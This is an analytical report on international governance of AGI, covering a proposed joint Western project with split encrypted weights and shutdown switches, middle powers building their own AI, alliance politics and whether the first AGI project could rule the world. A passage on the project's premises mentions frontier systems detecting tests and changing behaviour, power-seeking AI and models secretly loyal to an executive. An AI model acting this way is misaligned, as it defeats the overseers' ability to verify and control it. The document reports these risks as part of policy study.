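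### Locks against the largest member

The US might accept every rule in the treaty until the project reached AGI, and then take over the data centres. Forethought proposes three safeguards against this. Half of the computing power would be in founding countries other than the US. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. And the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

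The newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests doing the last of these with Shamir's Secret Sharing. The project could encrypt the weights, hide the key as one point on a random polynomial curve of degree five, and give each of the nine founders a different point. Any six points are enough to reconstruct the curve and find the key, while five reveal nothing about it. The US would need five partners to unlock the weights, but six allies could also unlock them without the US, which Washington might find hard to accept.

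Encryption may not protect the weights, because a data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it. Whoever controls the data centre at that moment may be able to copy them, and half of the data centres would be in the United States. Forethought proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible".

Shutdown switches also have a political problem. If each founder could use them alone, any of the nine governments could halt the project, and so could anyone who hacked one of those governments or bribed the right person in it. The author admitted that the US might refuse to allow the switches. In a milder version, each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy only its own. If the US owned about half, it could carry on with those after the others had destroyed theirs, so this version would slow a takeover rather than prevent it.

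### Why the United States might share

The United States has previously shared a technology it dominated. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the country could have built a global satellite network alone in the early 1960s but committed to an international one under little pressure from allies. The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries, and imposing an American system on them would have undermined that goal. It also needed other governments to permit ground stations on their territory.

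With AGI, the US would depend on its allies more than it did in the 1960s, because it cannot yet replace Taiwanese chip factories or Dutch chipmaking machines. But AGI would also matter far more to the armed forces, which would make Washington less willing to share. At that time, the US expected its technological lead to shrink, so it made sense to take control early and promise to renegotiate later. If an intelligence explosion made its AI lead grow, the US would have less reason to promise anything.

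Forethought thinks allies could offer money, talent and chips. Money may be the weakest reason to include them, since American companies have already bought most of the world's AI computing power without allied help. But Forethought expected the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continued, and allied money would be more welcome at that price.

A less obvious advantage of an international project is recruitment. Foreign researchers might not want to help the US become completely dominant, and some Americans might refuse to work for their own government. Both groups might be willing to join an international project and put up with strict security. The author thought this would matter most if AI researchers disliked the president.

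Chips are probably the best thing the allies could offer the US. Allied governments could put the project first in line for new chips, encourage ASML and TSMC to expand, and keep the best equipment away from countries outside the agreement. They could also threaten to withhold this help. The author conceded that such threats were "far outside the current realm of likelihood", but expected governments to behave differently if they thought AGI was close and feared losing all power over their future. Even a weak threat might be enough, since the allies would be asking for little and the US would still control most decisions. The author wanted the allies to strengthen their position by forming a group before they approached Washington.

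How much these considerations matter depends on what American leaders believe about AI. If they see it as another technology like electricity or the internet, they will mainly care about sharing the cost. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will care much more about security of supply, and their allies will be more desperate. Forethought thinks an international project is more likely in the second case, but expects the first to be closer to what happens. Nothing in current American policy suggests a move towards joint control.

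### The author's doubts

Forethought tentatively prefers this plan to the other realistic options. It would be easier to set up than a United Nations project and less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council, but it would have less legitimacy and be less likely to include China. The comparison with a purely American project is closer. Several governments would move more slowly than one, and the project might fall behind its rivals or lose control of its AI through incompetence. Secrets would also be harder to keep with more participants.

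The author was most hesitant about the comparison with well-regulated private companies. No government has run a project like this, its decisions might be worse than the companies', and it would concentrate a great deal of power in one organisation. Its safeguards also might not last. When Forethought examined the idea of a single Western project in 2024, it had not seen a plan with nearly strong enough checks, and it asked what would stop such a project from ignoring them once it was powerful. The encrypted weights and shutdown switches are meant to prevent this, but the US would find them the hardest parts to accept.

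After writing the proposal, the author became less convinced that the world needed it. The author increasingly suspected that AI would speed up its own progress less than many people expect if it could improve only software, without more chips. The first project to reach AGI would then be less likely to dominate the world, and there would be less need for several governments to control it. The author also thought companies might solve the problem of controlling AI because customers want products that follow instructions, which would make a monopoly with time to pause less valuable. Forethought does not plan to develop the idea further, but published it in case a sudden political change leaves governments looking for a design.

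## The case for allies with AI strength of their own

An ally's vote in a joint project could become worthless once the AI was running in American data centres. Some writers therefore want democratic allies to own frontier AI that Washington does not control. An ally with its own frontier AI could still defend its computer networks, run its economy and equip its forces if it fell out with the United States. If an American government turned authoritarian, or made a terrible mistake with its AI, other democracies would have comparable systems.

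These countries are middle powers such as Japan, Germany, Canada and the UK, which have substantial economic or technical strength but no leading AI developer. They would have to work together for years, and the American government could obstruct them throughout.

### What independence would cost

In March 2026 Anton Leicht had wanted only a hedge inside the American project. By June he was more worried, because a US export-control order had led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model for all users. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, worked out what the allies would need to build frontier AI themselves. He put the price at about $500 billion over four years, and his estimates for the parts add up to roughly that:

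| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies in member countries | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents | 3 |

Leicht is not an expert on chips or data centres and warned that his numbers for them "might be off by a lot", though he was fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

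The largest item would pay for about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, in data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. One major American developer has already scheduled about that much. Leicht argued that developers need far more computing power for experiments, later stages of training and the AI agents that do much of their work than for the final training run. This was a reply to optimists, who sometimes point to Chinese models whose final run cost only a few million dollars.

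The project would have to pay high salaries to lure people away from companies whose shares might make them rich. About seven founders would get hundreds of millions of dollars each, 150 senior researchers would earn $5–8 million a year, and some 3,000 technical staff would work under them. Most would come from American labs and bring those labs' methods. Leicht called this "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage" and expected it to get harder as the labs compartmentalised their secrets.

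The $80 billion for public support would fund things like electricity subsidies and payments to regions that hosted data centres. He called it "effectively a package of bribes".

The project would be organised like a private AI company, but governments would carry most of the early risk and own the result, as with the European aircraft maker Airbus. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the researchers and otherwise leave them alone. Leicht thought the project could produce its first model within months of opening its first data centres, and that this model would be a few months behind the best. If things went well, the project might reach the frontier about two years after launch.

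### Who would join and who might leave

The likely founders of Leicht's project are the EU, Canada and Australia. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI, he said the ideal group would also include Britain, Japan, South Korea, New Zealand and perhaps Taiwan. But he doubted that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American protection or still hope for a good deal with Washington. Without them, the project would lose British researchers and South Korean memory chips.

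Even the founding governments might leave if the United States offered them, one at a time, large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls. To prevent this, Leicht wants members to hand over most of their contributions of money and other resources at the start, with no right to take them back. A government that left would then lose its stake in a company that might become very valuable.

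The project would also need American chips, and Washington could forbid Nvidia to sell them. Leicht proposed a "coercion shield", in which the members would respond to a ban by withholding Dutch chipmaking machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory chips. This would hurt Nvidia directly, giving it a reason to lobby for the project. Leicht thought the Americans might give way because they would expect the project to fail anyway. He also called the shield "a highly risky bet", since it would use up leverage that could have helped the allies get access to American AI.

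Allies building their own AI capability would at first depend on their leverage as suppliers, and a coalition that could not make credible threats would probably never get its chips. Any allied coalition would also need American AI agents to write code until it had built its own agents.

Leicht did not expect any of this to happen. He could not imagine cautious finance ministries spending $500 billion on what they still considered a speculative technology, and he thought the price would rise by at least $100 billion if governments took six months to approve the money. He still preferred that the US build the models and its allies supply what they were good at. He said he would change his mind if Washington blocked that arrangement and allied politicians became willing to pay for an alternative.

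### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful in their blueprint, which Oxford's AI governance initiative published in November 2025. They start from the point that training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short companion article, compares this to writing a book and printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training one model, then each run it on their own computers under their own laws.

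The partnership would have a few core research sites rather than one for each member. Governments could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their rights to use the models could depend on how much they gave. Appointed leaders would run the project day to day, because waiting for every government to agree would be too slow.

Abecassis and colleagues projected that by 2028 a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. These figures are much lower than Leicht's, mainly because they cover one run and one cluster, while his covers everything a developer needs over four years. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in the blueprint that a leading lab may undertake several such projects a year and that members would probably have to invest much more to keep up. Leicht's total is therefore the better guide to what a finance minister would have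 to approve.

The blueprint also raises the possibility that clever methods could make up for fewer chips. It cites DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money, and suggests that the partnership focus on reliability and new approaches to reasoning. Leicht thought new approaches were unlikely to succeed, because if a much better method existed, an American lab with more chips and researchers would probably find it first.

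Recruitment may also be harder than the blueprint implies. Its count of 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers with ties to countries other than the US and China includes anyone born in one of those countries, even if they now work in California. The count therefore measures how many of these researchers the project could try to recruit.

### Is second place worth having?

Abecassis and colleagues say the investment is "not all-or-nothing", because a partnership that fell short of the frontier would still train researchers, collect good data and give its members more weight in negotiations. Leicht thinks a project built for independence would be pointless if it fell short. If Washington keeps the best AI to itself, a model several months behind will not protect anyone from it, and followers will find it harder to copy systems they cannot see. If Washington does not restrict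 access, countries can save money by buying American models.

A government that lost access to American AI during a trade dispute could still keep its hospitals and tax offices running on a model a year behind the frontier. Leicht accepts that such models have some uses and would let companies build them. But they would be little help if the American lead became large enough to disarm other countries, which is the danger that makes people want a second centre of power.

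### Cheaper ways to gain strength

Most proposals for middle powers are less ambitious. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several countries. None requires a country to train a frontier model by itself.

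*Middle power AI agency*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, proposes "modular sovereignty". Countries would pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, and keep national control over how they use the results. They would concentrate on AI for industry and infrastructure, where American companies are less dominant. China is already strong there, with 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore wants the countries to supply hospitals, power grids, ports and defence factories, whose owners care which government has authority over whoever operates the AI system, rather than compete on price.

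Much of the demand would come from governments. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and Brookings proposes that participating countries reserve a binding share of such purchases for one another's suppliers. A company with guaranteed orders can borrow against them, as Airbus did with its first aircraft sales. Brookings contrasts this with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on technical standards but had little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for.

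Modular sovereignty would make it harder for Washington to cripple an ally by cutting off a single service, but it would not give the ally anything to match a superintelligent American military system. Brookings expects it to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions. Brookings rejects threats like Leicht's coercion shield because it thinks they would provoke the confrontation that middle powers should try to avoid.

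A less expensive option is to trade data centres for access to American models. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggested that a country offer to get a gigawatt of computing power running for an American lab within one to two years. In return, the lab would promise to release its models there whenever it released them in the United States. The lab could pay for the construction, and would then have a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions that would force it to break its promise.

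Leicht preferred deals with companies to deals with the US government, which can bring in unrelated demands. Britain's technology agreement with the US ran into trouble after American negotiators brought up food safety standards. But he knew of no data-centre deal that already guaranteed access. Such a guarantee would also cover only commercial products, so if Washington kept a model off the American market too, the lab could deny the ally access without breaking its promise.

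In a 2026 newsletter essay, Forethought gave a reason why access to AI could be enough to keep middle powers rich. AI needs factories, workers, expertise and established brands to produce much of value, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies also had to compete on price, much of the new wealth would go to their customers. Forethought does not count on this outcome. It opens the essay with the possibility that the US ends up producing 99% of world output, and it suggests that middle powers buy large stakes in AI companies and prepare to turn to China if the US cuts them off.

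In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj replied to Leicht that allies should first pool their positions in the supply chain and use them to bargain for access. The Dutch have gained little from controlling ASML because the US can put pressure on them in many other ways, but a group might do better. Washington could break up the group one member at a time, as it could with the Moonshot, but the allies would find out whether they could stick together before they had spent $500 billion.

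### Would stronger allies make the world safer?

All this could be good for the allies without being good for anyone else. The Forethought essay tries to answer the wider question, though its author lives in Britain and admits to being biased. It gives six reasons to want strong middle powers:

- The world would not depend on the American political system continuing to work.
- Many middle-power democracies look sturdier than the United States, so democracy would be more likely to survive.
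- Middle powers would want the US to stay democratic and to have several AI companies competing for their business.
- Different countries could try different ways of governing a society with AGI.
- They might persuade the US and China to slow down reckless development.
- Countries that have to bargain tend to justify their demands by appealing to shared values, which may lead to fairer agreements.

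The reasons against allies having AI strength of their own are that war is more likely when more states are powerful, that competition could push countries to build dangerous technology or hand power to AI they cannot control, and that weapons that favour the attacker would be harder to keep from spreading. Alerting the middle powers to the prospect of superintelligence might also bring it sooner.

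Most of the benefits concern tyranny and domination, while the costs mainly concern war, loss of control and dangerous weapons. So the benefits will seem to outweigh the costs to people who fear an all-powerful America more than an engineered plague. The main exception among the benefits is the possible slowdown, which would help with loss of control, but a middle power that had just spent $500 billion on catching up might be especially unlikely to ask for one.

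The Forethought author wants strong middle powers but does not recommend that they build their own frontier AI, because catching up seems too hard. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for research proposals worth about $10 million, similarly asserts that AI will probably be safer if more democracies shape it. It mentions roles for them such as chip supply, data centres and independent testing.

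### What another project would change

Hadshar and Davidson's 2024 analysis of a single Western project, written for Forethought, helps show what an extra project would do. But they mostly discuss American companies, and some of their points apply differently when the extra project belongs to other governments.

Competition can encourage developers to rush, but Hadshar and Davidson note that it can also lead them to publish safety research to look responsible. They thought regulation could limit the rush among American companies. No single government could regulate both an American project and an allied one, so the two sides would need an agreement. A project that started years behind would have a strong reason to hurry, and Leicht expects his czars to warn governments that come close to "impeding progress".

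An allied project could also shorten the West's lead over China. If all Western chips went to one project, it might get far enough ahead to pause for safety work. Chips in allied data centres would not be available to that project.

The effect on theft is easier to judge for allied governments than for companies. Hadshar and Davidson were not very worried about having to guard several projects, because the US government could impose strict security on every American lab, but it could not do that in Europe. Leicht's proposed project would have data centres in several countries and be staffed with people who knew American labs' methods, so the US government would have reason to see the project as a leak from the start.

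An allied project would guard against concentration of power better than another American company would. Hadshar and Davidson trust competition between developers more than a single project's internal rules, which it could later drop. But the same president could put pressure on every American company. A project under other governments would be outside his direct control, though it would be a real check only if its AI were nearly as good as the American companies' AI.

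Hadshar and Davidson thought that how well AI projects were run mattered more than how many there were. An allied project with poor security and no plan to slow down could make the world more dangerous even if it balanced US power.

### Pressure from Washington

American officials want their allies to rely on American AI. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the US must "ensure American-led systems are the global default". He is the architect of Pax Silica, the supply-chain alliance that the Netherlands joined in June 2026.

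Pax Silica began in December 2025. Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* promise to cooperate on everything from minerals to frontier models, reduce "excessive dependencies" and try to give trusted partners access to AI technology. The declaration does not forbid them from building their own AI. The European Commission has confirmed that it is not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. France at first opposed joining, but the EU joined in late June.

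A draft letter from the State Department took a harder line. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August that the letter, addressed to the 35 countries that had signed a related American statement on AI, said members of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined as well as Pax Silica. But the draft did not name China, and Brookings points out that the wording could cover an independent project by American allies.

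This is weak evidence that Washington would try to stop such a project, because the draft was undated and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The draft does show that some American officials have considered asking for exclusive loyalty, which is more than the declaration requires.

The alliance has since grown more ambitious. On 15 November, the US and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect AI technology and infrastructure together. The signatories named in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) include Britain, Japan and South Korea, the three countries Leicht thought unlikely to join his coalition, and Australia, which he had counted as a founder. No EU member was among them. A few days earlier, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*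 (Euronews, 2026) reported that EU governments were worried about vague definitions and their freedom to regulate. The Chinese news article *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (凤凰网, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands still expected to sign that week.

If persuasion failed, the US would have stronger tools. According to Brookings, it could attach conditions to sales of advanced chips, tighten terms for cloud computing and apply pressure through security relationships. Leicht adds tariffs and the withdrawal of intelligence, which would be especially painful for Europe during the war in Ukraine.

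### What the allies had by late 2026

None of the main allied efforts had money or chips on the scale of the Moonshot. The largest was the EU's plan for AI gigafactories. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven, with up to €10 billion of public money and a target of at least €20 billion from private investors. According to Brookings, five American companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI.

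The gigafactories are also late. Abecassis and colleagues had expected five by 2027, with more than 100,000 chips each. Brookings now expects the first to open around the middle of 2028, and EU countries are still competing to host them. Seven sites with 100,000 chips each would together have less than a quarter of the chips in Leicht's plan. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, already running in 2025, has 24,000.

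Japan's main effort is Noetra, which 44 companies and organisations have backed to develop AI for robots and industry. It plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, less than 1% of Leicht's figure of 3 million, though Rubin chips are newer than the ones he had in mind. Noetra aims to have a general model around the 2028 fiscal year and one for robotics around 2030.

South Korea has produced more models. Its government supports several competing groups of companies. Epoch AI's list of notable models included eight from South Korea in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, and four more Korean models from the first half of 2026 made the list. Brookings considers this output striking for the money involved, though the models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

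Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, still trains models but has expanded into hosting other companies' models and selling computing capacity. It depends increasingly on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft for finance and customers.

European leaders were still announcing new plans in December, when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the head of ASML backed several industrial AI initiatives at a Paris summit organised by President Macron (Kitson, 2026, *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap*). Brookings recommends industrial AI, which is a much less ambitious goal than developing AGI independently.

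## How large and lasting the advantage would be

Brookings's advice to concentrate on industrial AI suits a modest American lead. The value of the other proposals, such as an allied vote, a second AI project or a threat to withhold chipmaking machines, also depends on how far ahead the United States gets and how long it stays ahead.

The lead might be only a few months, with rivals copying each advance. It might be large, but nuclear weapons and trade would still protect other countries. Or it might be what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, so that nobody could resist whoever held it.

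### A lead of a few months

*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says the American lead over China has fallen from an assumed year or more to two or three months, but it does not explain how the lead was measured. China's best models are also easy to get. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* reports that on 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models, which anyone can download, on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best American models.

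Such comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell and run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outside users. The real American lead may therefore be longer than the public models suggest, unless Chinese companies are holding back just as much.

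The faster AI improves, the more a lead of a few months matters. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At the older pace, a country three months ahead would have models that could do tasks about a third longer than its rival's models could. At the newer pace, the tasks would be 1.8 times as long with a three-month lead and ten times as long with a one-year lead.

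With a lead of a few months, a US government free to act as it chose could keep a new model from its rivals for a few months, or find flaws in their software before they did. It could not make China accept limits on AI. It might not even get its best models into military service in time, because certifying a supplier and its model can take over a year, according to The Cipher Brief. Slowing down would also be risky, because a pause as long as Aschenbrenner had in mind would last longer than the lead.

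Allies would gain little from a veto in this case. They could buy or download nearly equivalent models from someone else, and three months of consultation before a release would use up the whole lead. An allied project that ran a few months late would be more useful, because its models would be about as good as China's. Allies could also help lengthen the lead by tightening controls on chipmaking machines, or join talks with China about slowing down together.

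### Is AI speeding up its own progress?

A short lead could become a long one if AI took over AI research, because whoever automated it first might then improve fastest. If the United States moved at twice China's speed for a year, a three-month lead would grow to 15 months of progress at China's pace. If Chinese developers used AI in the same way, both countries would speed up and the gap might not widen.

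Kinniment and colleagues found that public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The models did much worse when a task called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter because research involves choosing what to work on, and developers cannot easily train a model to do that when the results take months to appear.

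The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings, AI itself probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further one. But outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

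Google's evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab credited an unusually good result for one of its Gemini 4 models to more computing power and organisational investment, according to the news site Decrypt. On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, since AI might do more of the work while the remaining problems get harder. The October report is the better evidence because it contains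 measurements.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam thinks the usual forecasts are far too fast. He compared the length of task AI completes 80% of the time, as estimated from METR's tests, with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI's model and 41 times too long for Google's. His figures imply that AI could reliably handle tasks of only about ten minutes at either company. He discusses the objections that some of the real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead. Anthropic could settle whether it is ahead by publishing its data.

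### A large lead that nuclear weapons still limit

The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that if the United States outpaced China for several years, it might still be unable to give orders to a country with nuclear weapons. This could be true even if it had much better conventional weapons, a far larger economy and the only superintelligence.

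Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and it has kept them despite American pressure. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country that weak would have needed a powerful ally. Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which size and strength mattered most, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome, and having better AI would not make the United States care more about Taiwan.

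To escape this, a country would have to destroy all its opponent's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Destroying them all would mean hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same moment, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If the opponent had 100 weapons in separate places, and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the attacker would destroy all of them only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a single surviving weapon could destroy a city. The opponent could make its weapons harder to destroy by using decoys, moving them at random or, in a suggestion Fearon passes on, keeping missile submarines in lakes such as Baikal.

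He thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to build. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a missile shield would not stop bombs that arrived by other routes. Russia has developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences, and a desperate government could smuggle in small devices the way drugs are smuggled. A cyberattack on an opponent's command system might work faster, but its effects would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The opponent could make a cyberattack harder by isolating its systems from outside networks and using codes printed on paper.

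However, a superintelligent attacker might not need 100 separate successes, because it might find one flaw that all 100 weapons shared. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defences and disables enemy command systems as a real possibility. Fearon doubts the value of trying to define abilities that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that people may be no better able to judge whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power than gorillas are to work out how humans might defeat them.

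That is a good reason not to be certain, but it does not explain how the attack would work, and Fearon has answered most of the proposed methods. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. His argument is also weaker if events move quickly, because new submarines and hidden weapons take years to build and an intelligence explosion might give only months of warning. But the attacker would also face delays, since it would need new sensors and missiles.

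A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and that if AGI undermines deterrence, the danger will be grave whoever wins. Two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues warn that even a mistaken belief that deterrence was failing could lead a government to attack first.

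Nuclear weapons would protect America's allies less than they would protect its enemies. Among the main allies, only Britain and France have them, and neither would risk a nuclear war over a tariff or the price of an AI service. An unconstrained US government with this kind of lead could therefore set the terms of trade, threaten to cut off AI that other economies relied on, and win conventional wars against countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon compares AI's possible battlefield effects to those of drones, which helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

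The allies' best protection would be trade. While American industry still needed Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and foreign customers, the United States would hurt itself by bullying them. The allies' ability to restrain the United States would probably matter most in this case, because the American lead would be large enough to abuse and the allies would still have something to withhold. An allied model would be useful in a dispute even if it were a year behind, and votes in a shared project would be harder to ignore while the project needed its members' supplies. Allied restraint would also have a bigger downside than with a short lead, because delays and leaks could waste an advantage that had taken years to build.

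### Could the first AGI project end up governing the world?

With a decisive lead, the United States could ignore both trade and nuclear weapons. Forethought thinks a lead like that could turn the first project to build AGI into a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it. The argument has three premises:

1. The AI obeys the project's board. Someone has to decide whose instructions it follows when its written rules are unclear or need changing, and the obvious choice is the body in charge.
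2. After AGI, progress is fast, lasts a long time and happens mostly inside that one project.
3. Nobody stops the project before it is too strong to stop.

If all three hold, the project decides what happens next. It might hand power back, for example by giving its models to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

Developers may fail to make the AI obey anyone. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. Today's frontier systems can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response, which makes obedience hard to confirm. The number of governments on the board would matter little if the AI did not obey the board. An obedient AI might also obey someone else, such as a chief executive who had secretly made it loyal to them, or it might have limits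 that the board could not remove.

The premise about speed has some expert support. More than half the participants in the same survey saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But nobody has yet shown that AI research can keep accelerating by itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the process as a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces better AI. If each round takes less time than the last, without any more chips, the result is an intelligence explosion.

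METR's findings at Anthropic made Davidson much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research completely, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. Progress had roughly doubled in speed without an obvious shortage of chips for experiments, which counts against the strictest version of the view that computing power limits progress. He thinks computing power could still become the limit later, and that some better methods may emerge only when developers train larger models. If there is no explosion, he expects automated research to make AI progress two to three times faster.

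Chips also affect whether progress would stay inside one project. A project could outpace all others with the chips it already had if better software was enough. But if it kept needing new chips, it would depend on suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which could ask for something in return. A chip shortage would therefore slow the intelligence explosion and preserve the suppliers' influence over it. Theft could also spread the advantage, and some writers whom Rendall and colleagues cite think spying would make any lead short-lived. But if AGI led to superintelligence in only a few weeks, a thief or a rival three months behind might be too late.

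The last premise depends partly on who runs the project. A company's own government could take it over, but only other countries could check a government. Those countries might threaten war, or refuse to supply chipmaking equipment, unless they received the model weights. Forethought expects such threats to work less well against a coalition, which would have more military power and fewer potential enemies. Shared control would therefore make the project more likely to rule the world, though it would make a single leader less likely to. The premise also depends on the speed of progress, because a faster intelligence explosion would give outsiders less time to understand what was happening and agree on a response.

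Forethought's author became less keen on an international project because of doubts about a fast explosion. Davidson's more recent assessment leans moderately towards a fast explosion. If Forethought's author is right, other countries are more likely to still be able to resist whoever leads.

If the premises did hold, a US government free to act as it chose could stop every other country from building superintelligence and take the resources of space for itself. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, discusses the fall of the Communist Party or the loss of great-power status as outcomes China might expect if the US alone had superintelligence. The same freedom would also have safety advantages, because the US could prevent the spread of dangerous weapons and pause AI development whenever it needed to. Forethought thinks even a few months' pause could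 be hugely valuable at that stage, because AI systems could do far more safety research than people can now.

By then it would be too late for allies to start a second project or stop sending chips. They could restrain the United States only through limits already built into the project and its AI. Forethought roughly gauges what such limits might be worth by counting how many people the project's rulers would represent. Replacing a dictator with a coalition of democracies would raise the number from one to hundreds of millions, while including the whole world would raise it only about tenfold more. But an elected American president also represents a large population. The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal have about 760 million people, a little over twice as many as the United States. By this count, allied restraint adds a great deal only if the president would otherwise become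 a dictator.

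## Whether allies could actually restrain the United States

Every distributed arrangement relies on allies being able to stop the United States from doing something it is determined to do. Forethought thinks a joint project can provide most of the benefits of such an arrangement if allies have real influence over only a few decisions. Its "Intelsat for AGI" plan is specific enough to check whether allies would have that influence.

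### Counting the votes

With 52% of the votes, the US could settle ordinary questions alone. A major decision needs two-thirds, so the US would need another 14.7%. The eight other founders hold 15% between them. If all eight sided with the US, the vote would pass by a third of a percentage point.

| Votes in favour | Points | Two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|
| US alone | 52 | No |
| US and countries in good standing | 62 | No |
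| US and the eight other founders | 67 | Yes |
| US and all later investors | 75 | Yes |
| Everyone except the US | 48 | No |

To block a major decision, opponents would need more than 33.3 of the 48 points the US does not hold. The eight founders have less than half of what is needed. The later investors and the countries in good standing have 33 between them, so even together they would fall just short without help from a founder. Opponents would have to unite about 70% of the non-American votes, spread across many governments, while the US would need to win over only 31%.

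The table assumes that all equity carries votes, but companies can buy some of the later investors' 23 points and would get no votes for them. If companies bought 22 of those points and the project counted only voting equity, the US would have 52 of 78 votes, exactly two-thirds, and could make every major decision alone. If the companies' shares stayed in the total instead, the US would still need 14.7 points from the 26 that other governments held, and the eight founders together could block it. The draft treaty in Forethought's proposal does not specify which method applies.

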